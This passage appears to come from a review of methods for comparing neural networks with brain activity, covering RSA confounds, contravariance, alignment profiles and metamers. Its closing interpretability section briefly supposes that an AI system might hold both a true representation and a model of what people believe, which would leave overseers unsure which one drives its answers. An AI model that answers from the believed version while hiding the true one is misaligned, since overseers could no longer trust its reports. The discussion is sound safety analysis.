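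The study combined several layers of each network into 960 to 3,840 features, so it does not show how a narrow layer would do. The low dimensionality is encouraging for a narrow layer, since 26 units can span ten or even twenty directions. If a 26-unit layer missed one of the leading directions in these areas, its width would not be the reason. Higher visual and auditory areas would need their own references, because the study stops at hV4.

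## Why a high score does not show what a network has learned

Every score described so far compares two systems' responses to one set of stimuli, but none identifies which feature of the stimuli produced those responses. If two features vary together across an experiment's pictures, a system that responds to one will resemble a system that responds to the other.

### When two features vary together

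Suppose one system responds only to how glossy an object is and another only to how round it is, and we can rate both features from 0 to 10. An experimenter can choose between two sets of pictures, both of which include a light bulb and a dog.

| Object | Glossiness | Roundness | Picture set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 9 | 9 | Both |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | Both |
| Balloon | 8 | 10 | First |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | First |
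| Square mirror | 10 | 1 | Second |
| Ball of wool | 1 | 10 | Second |

Each system's RDM holds the differences between its own ratings. In the first set, glossy objects are also round, and the two RDMs correlate at 0.95 (Pearson's $r$) although the systems respond to different features. In the second set, they correlate at −0.42.

Linear prediction has the same weakness. A weight fitted to the first set predicts the glossiness system's responses from the roundness system's with a correlation of 0.98, but on the second set the same weight gives a correlation of −0.32. Testing on held-out pictures would not expose the problem if those pictures also mixed glossy round things with dull angular ones.

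In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a similar example with shape and surface reflectance. They use the term "mimic effect" for a match between systems that use different features, and "modulation effect" for a score that changes with the choice of stimuli.

Their simplest simulation shows that two systems can measure similarity differently and still have strongly correlated similarity tables, and that the correlation depends on the inputs. Each input is a pair of numbers. One system judges similarity by the straight-line distance between two inputs, and the other by the angle between them, measured from the origin. When the inputs form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the centres are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the clusters and the correlation is high. When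 the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are the same distance apart but the angle between them is zero, so only the first system separates the clusters and the correlation is low.

The next simulation used full-sized networks. The researchers trained one copy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, at a position that indicated the category. These copies learned to find the pixel, so they classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than guessing on the originals.

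Whether a pixel-finding network resembled the normal one depended on where the pixels were. In one version, the researchers chose ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the normal network. On altered photographs, this network's RDM matched the normal network's about as well as a second normally trained network's RDM would. When the positions were unrelated to those distances, or reversed them, the match was much worse. On the original photographs, every pixel-finding network matched poorly.

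Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the exercise with recordings from monkey IT cortex, using 3,200 pictures in eight categories and a small white patch in place of the pixel. A network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The researchers had searched for patch positions that reproduced the monkeys' RDM, which makes the match less surprising.

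Their last study removes that advantage. It used human IT responses to the 92 object pictures described in connection with RSA. The researchers placed the pixels by hand, following only the categories' hierarchy. They put pixels for animate things closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, and networks trained on randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

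None of this proves that a confound produced any published match, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the hard work of finding real confounds is still to be done. But a feature can evidently pass the test just by varying less within broad categories than between them, and in ordinary photographs colour, texture and outline probably all vary this way. The earlier comparison of people and monkeys fits this concern, since the two species' RDMs matched well across all 92 pictures but not among the human faces alone.

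One possible defence is that a system's representation is its pattern of similarities and differences, so equal RDMs mean equal representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that RDMs depend on the stimuli. By that definition, the glossiness and roundness systems represent the world alike when shown a balloon and a cat, but differently when shown a mirror and a ball of wool.

### Two results from 2021

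How well a network matches the brain depends partly on how the two are compared. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine designs from an earlier generation of vision networks with fMRI responses in human inferior temporal cortex (IT) to 62 pictures of objects. Training improved the match with IT, and reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data improved it further. After both steps, all nine designs did about equally well.

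The researchers took this to mean that what the networks have in common matters more than how they differ. They may be right, but the result also means that the experiment could not distinguish between the nine designs, so a good score for any one of them was not evidence for its particular design.

*Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human fMRI data. For real-world objects, some networks fully captured the geometry of early visual areas, but none did so for higher areas. For artificial objects, none fully captured the geometry of either. Dujmović and colleagues cite this study as a case in which the match between networks and the brain depends on the stimuli.

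The two results are compatible. Many features vary together in photographs of familiar objects, and reweighting can emphasise whichever of a network's features best fit the brain data. Artificial objects break some of these correlations, so reweighting is less able to compensate for a network's reliance on the wrong feature.

### From prediction to mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inferences over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of the usual argument. Researchers can reasonably accept that if a model does what the brain does, it will predict brain activity. Many then infer the converse, that a model does what the brain does if it predicts brain activity. This is a fallacy because different mechanisms can produce the same result, as when a pendulum clock and a quartz clock show the same time.

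Guest and Martin add that anyone who accepts the reversed statement must also accept that a model which does not do what the brain does will fail to predict brain activity. Few researchers would accept this, because today's networks predict brain activity despite differing from brains in many obvious ways. Guest and Martin recommend starting with a proposed mechanism and building it into the model, so that a later match counts as evidence for that mechanism.

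Their point is correct as logic, but scientists can also treat a match as evidence that raises a probability. How far it does so depends on how often models with a *different* mechanism would match just as well:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{different})}.$$

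Suppose a network has a 20% chance of sharing the brain's mechanism, and one that does would match 90% of the time. A match raises that chance to only 27% if 60% of networks with other mechanisms would also match, but to 69% if only 10% of them would. The disagreement in this field is largely about how often networks with other mechanisms would match. The pixel-finding networks and the nine tied designs both suggest that this happens often for ordinary photographs and ordinary scores.

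Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, propose testing networks with better experiments. Psychologists usually find out what a system responds to by varying one feature and holding the others fixed, but benchmarks that score networks on photographs let everything vary at once. Networks trained to recognise objects often rely on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Because texture and shape go together in photographs, a network that uses texture can still predict the responses of a brain area that codes shape.

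Published commentaries on that article gave two main replies. Some researchers attribute the failures to how today's networks are trained and regard them as temporary. Others regard networks as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network doesn't refute the approach. The second reply is fair, but if some network can be found to fit almost any result, finding one that fits is weak evidence for that network.

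### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

The best theoretical reason to expect networks and brains to share more than their outputs is the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins (2024) describe in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. A network that only has to separate boats from cats can look for blue water, but that shortcut and most others fail when the network has to recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle and against any background. If the task is hard enough, the remaining solutions should resemble one another, and the brain's solution should be among them.

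This predicts that networks should become more similar to brains as they get better at their tasks. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found such a trend in 630 networks. It used centred kernel alignment to compare 594 vision networks and 36 language models with fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The language models could be included because the photographs come with captions. Similarity to the brain correlated with performance at 0.89 for language models, measured on a composite of reasoning and knowledge tests, and at 0.53 for vision networks, measured by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In networks saved at intervals during training, similarity to the brain rose before performance did.

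A correlation of 0.53 leaves about 72% of the variance among vision networks unexplained. The higher correlation for language models comes from only 36 models, and the better ones also tend to be larger, so size could explain both scores. It seems unlikely that skill at mathematics makes a model's response to a caption resemble a person's response to a photograph.

Separating such causes requires training networks that differ in only one respect. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, using a vision network that learns from unlabelled pictures. They fitted linear models to predict fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG responses recorded from four other people. Larger versions of the network predicted the fMRI data better, and longer training also improved prediction. Regions far from primary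 visual cortex took the most training to reach half of their final score, as one might expect from the contravariance principle if those regions do the harder work.

Network size had a consistent but small effect. Increasing the number of weights about fiftyfold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion, raised the average correlation across the cortex from 0.096 to 0.107, with the largest gains in high-level regions. Training mattered more, raising the largest network's average from 0.03 to 0.09. Even so, that network had a third of its final score before training and half of it after about 2% of training. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from features that are easy to acquire.

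Qian, Geisler and Wei report the opposite trend in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They compared only the part of each system's activity that separates categories. For a pair of categories such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in a system's activity that best separates the two. Each picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how car-like or chair-like the picture is to that system. They then correlated two systems' decision variables across pictures of a single category.

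Two systems can classify every picture correctly and still disagree about which cars look most like chairs. The decision-variable correlation is sensitive to that disagreement. To correct for noise, the researchers split each system's units into two random halves and divided the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system. If halves of the same system correlate at 0.8 and halves of different systems at 0.4, the corrected value is 0.5.

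The data came from 100 recording sites in each of two monkeys, with the same 3,200 pictures that Dujmović and colleagues used. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. Those of 43 networks trained on ImageNet correlated with the monkeys' at only 0.29 on average. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to match the monkeys less closely (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match). For thirteen networks trained on larger datasets, the correlation with the monkeys was lower still, at 0.24.

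Networks trained on more data had seemed to behave more like people on an older measure, which counts how often two systems make the same errors. Qian and colleagues traced part of that result to accuracy. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, cannot exceed $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$ when two systems' accuracies differ by $d$. With a difference of 50 percentage points, the ceiling is 0.2 however alike the decisions are, so a network can seem to become more human just by making fewer mistakes on hard pictures.

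These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Shen and colleagues and Raugel and colleagues scored the whole response to a picture, while Qian and colleagues scored only the few directions that distinguish categories. Qian and colleagues also used the layer just before the output in every network. Final layers often resemble cortex less than intermediate ones, as the face networks showed, and this difference could well be larger in more accurate classifiers. Repeating the analysis on the layer of each network that best matches cortex would test this.

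*Only Brains Align with Brains* offers an interpretation that fits all three results. Photographs have strong statistical regularities, so any system that learns from them may acquire similar general-purpose features. Acquiring those features would raise the scores of weak and middling networks. After that, there may be many ways to combine the features to do a task, and further training could push networks towards solutions unlike the brain's. If so, the contravariance principle may still hold, but recognising objects in photographs is too easy a task to single out the brain's solution.

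### Forty-seven models and ten people

The same study was designed to measure how well current scores separate models, and then to add a stricter test. Its 47 vision models varied widely in design and training. Twenty-six shared one design and were trained on the same four million indoor scenes, but for different tasks, such as estimating depth. Others had learned to label photographs, match pictures with captions, recognise actions in video, fill in missing parts of videos, or reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

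The brain data came from ten people who watched three-second video clips in an fMRI scanner. They saw each of 1,000 training clips three times and each of 102 test clips ten times. The researchers divided visual cortex into 19 regions. For each model and region, they used the training clips to choose the best of up to 15 layers, then scored that layer on the test clips with RSA and linear prediction.

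V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, had the highest scores overall. Two versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and the model that reconstructs scenes were close behind. The researchers counted a model as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% interval, which they computed by repeatedly resampling the ten people. In most regions, several models tied for best.

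With linear prediction, the best models predicted brain activity in almost every region at least as well as one person's brain predicts another's. They would therefore pass the simplest version of the NeuroAI Turing Test by this measure, but not by RSA. With RSA, one of the highest-scoring V-JEPA 2 models reached 86% of the brain-to-brain score in V6, a region of the upper visual pathway, but only 30% in the fusiform face complex.

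Some of the ties may be due to the small sample of ten people, which makes the intervals wide. Resampling people also includes differences between them that affect every model alike. Comparing two models' scores within each person would cancel those differences and probably distinguish more models.

The stricter test uses the relations between regions. The researchers took one region in one person, such as primary visual cortex (V1), and scored its similarity to all 19 regions in another person. These 19 scores form a profile, which they call an alignment pattern. A layer that really resembles V1 should have V1's profile, so it should be similar to the neighbouring area V2 and much less similar to regions that respond to faces. Profile similarity is the correlation between the layer's profile and the brain region's.

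An invented example with four regions shows how the test can separate two tied models:

| Region compared with | V1 in another person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MT (motion) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fusiform face complex | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the V1 profile | | 1.00 | −0.37 |

Both models score 0.5 in V1, so a standard benchmark would rank them equal. Model A has the selectivity of V1, whereas Model B is about equally similar to every region, which suggests that it has a broad set of features that can partly reproduce any region's geometry.

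In the real data, each region's profile was highly consistent from person to person and differed from the profiles of other regions. As an outside check, the researchers compared the profiles with the density of nerve-fibre connections between regions, estimated from brain scans of 1,065 other people. In six regions, including the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3, the profiles matched the connection densities more closely than expected by chance.

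Every model's profile matched the brain's less closely than people's brain profiles match one another. The models with the best scores in a region often did not have the best profiles, and V-JEPA 2's profiles were particularly poor. When the researchers required a model to tie for both the best score and the best profile, far fewer candidates remained in most regions, and V-JEPA 2 was ruled out in most regions.

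The researchers conclude that a model can predict a brain region well without being a good model of it. V-JEPA 2 would be an example for V1 in their data, because it does about equally well on V1 and higher areas under linear prediction. A faithful model of V1 should not be able to do that, since features become more complex from V1 onwards.

The profile test has two weaknesses. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so Model A would keep its perfect profile even if all its scores were a tenth as large. The test is therefore useful only alongside the ordinary score. It may also favour brains over models, because fMRI blurs together the signals of neighbouring regions. This makes V1 look like V2 in both people, while a model's activity has no such blurring. Blurring the models' features in the same way would be difficult, but simulated scans of a known network could show how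 much of the gap between brains and models the blurring explains.

The profiles are also correlations over one set of clips. A confound that follows the same hierarchy as the visual areas could in principle reproduce them, though it would have to be more complex than a single pixel.

### Experiments that can tell rivals apart

The most direct remedy is to choose stimuli on which the candidate explanations disagree. Dujmović and colleagues recommend the "controversial stimuli" of Golan and colleagues, images for which different models make contrasting predictions. The mirror and the ball of wool in the first example are stimuli of this kind. A brain area that codes glossiness would place the mirror close to the light bulb, while one that codes roundness would place the ball of wool close to it.

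When comparing two large networks, nobody knows in advance which features to vary independently. But a researcher can run both networks on a large pool of pictures and select the subset for which their RDMs agree least. Showing that subset to people in a scanner would distinguish the networks better than showing them a larger random sample. The scans may show that neither network predicts the brain's response, which a random sample could easily have concealed.

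Model metamers are stimuli made to test what a layer ignores. To make one, a researcher starts from noise and adjusts it until a chosen layer responds to it as it does to a natural picture or sound. If the layer discards the same information as human perception, people should find the two stimuli alike, or at least recognise the metamer as the same object or word. People often can't recognise metamers made from standard networks. Qian and colleagues cite a study that found metamers easier for people to recognise when they came from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

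These robust networks resemble people in what they ignore, but that did not make them judge individual pictures more like monkeys do. Qian and colleagues tested nine of them and found that the networks' decision variables correlated with the monkeys' at 0.27, slightly less than those of ordinary networks. The robust networks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.69.

Metamers would suit a bottleneck layer particularly well because it has to discard so much. The speech recogniser of Wingfield and colleagues reduces 720 input numbers to 26, so around any given sound, at least 694 independent kinds of small change to the input leave the 26 units essentially unaffected. Generating very different sounds that produce the same 26 numbers and playing them to listeners would reveal much of what the layer has dropped. If the metamers of "b" sounded like "b" in different voices, the layer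 would share at least one invariance with human listeners, which an RDM match cannot establish.

A third approach uses the network to control brain responses. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicts fMRI responses to sentences from the activity of a GPT language model. They used it to pick new sentences that should strongly drive or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had the intended effects in new participants. This is harder than predicting responses to a random sample of sentences, since the chosen sentences are extreme. But the researchers picked them from existing text, where many features occur together, so the result does not show which feature was responsible.

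Researchers can also change the network, much more freely than they can change a brain. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one design, one on 10 million ordinary photographs, one on as many satellite images and one on as many microscope images of cells. Training made all three more similar to the brain, but the copy trained on ordinary photographs scored highest in every kind of region, including V1.

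Networks that had never seen an everyday scene still partly matched V1, so part of the match must rest on simple statistics that very different kinds of image share. The rest depends on the kind of images used in training, but Raugel and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the advantage of everyday scenes comes from low-level properties, such as natural colours and textures, or from meaningful content. The advantage could also arise because the test photographs resemble the everyday scenes used in training.

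Changing the network in this way shows what raises a score, but not necessarily which features the network uses. Moving the speech recogniser's bottleneck had the same limit. A more targeted change would be to train two copies of the network on pictures in which glossiness and roundness are unrelated, one to report glossiness and the other to report roundness. The two copies could then be compared on new pictures of the same kind to see which better matches a given cortical area.

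### Consequences for interpretability

An RDM match supports only the claim that a layer and a brain area arrange the tested stimuli in similar ways. This limits its use as a way to interpret the layer without labelling its units. A researcher who had only the RDMs of the pixel-finding networks would have concluded that they represent objects much as IT cortex does, when they had learned to look for one spot on the image. Testing them on unaltered photographs immediately revealed this. An RDM match can still suggest what to test next inside the network.

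The same question matters in AI safety, where one hope is that networks and brains naturally arrive at the same concepts. If they do, each human concept would have a counterpart inside the network, which should make it much easier to find. Researchers call the problem of finding these counterparts in an AI system ontology identification. One strong version of the idea, the natural abstractions hypothesis, holds that the world itself divides into a limited set of useful summaries that nearly any capable learner will find. Huh and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' representations converge as the networks improve.

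The evidence in this section supports only the weak claim that networks and brains that see similar pictures come to share some structure, and that training increases it. The results from satellite and cell images suggest that this shared structure depends on experience as well as on the structure of the world. The robust networks in Qian and colleagues' study also became more similar to one another without becoming more similar to the monkeys, so similarity among AI systems is poor evidence that they share our concepts.

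A partial match may be the least helpful kind for safety, because a network could share many concepts with people and still contain others that predicting brain activity linearly from the network's layers would never reveal. A capable system could also hold one representation of what is true and another of what a person would believe to be true. Both might match human brain activity closely, so an overseer who located a human-like concept would still need to know which of the two determined the system's answers.

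Testing what a network has learned requires intervening in it. In the speech recogniser, a researcher could find the direction in the 26-unit layer that separates "m" from "b", which are both lip sounds, though only "m" is nasal. Pushing the layer's activity along that direction while the network receives "b" should make it output "m". If the direction represents nasal sounds in general, the same push should also change "d" to "n". If only the first change occurred, the layer would encode the difference between "b" and "m" but not nasality in general, however well its RDM matched that of auditory cortex.
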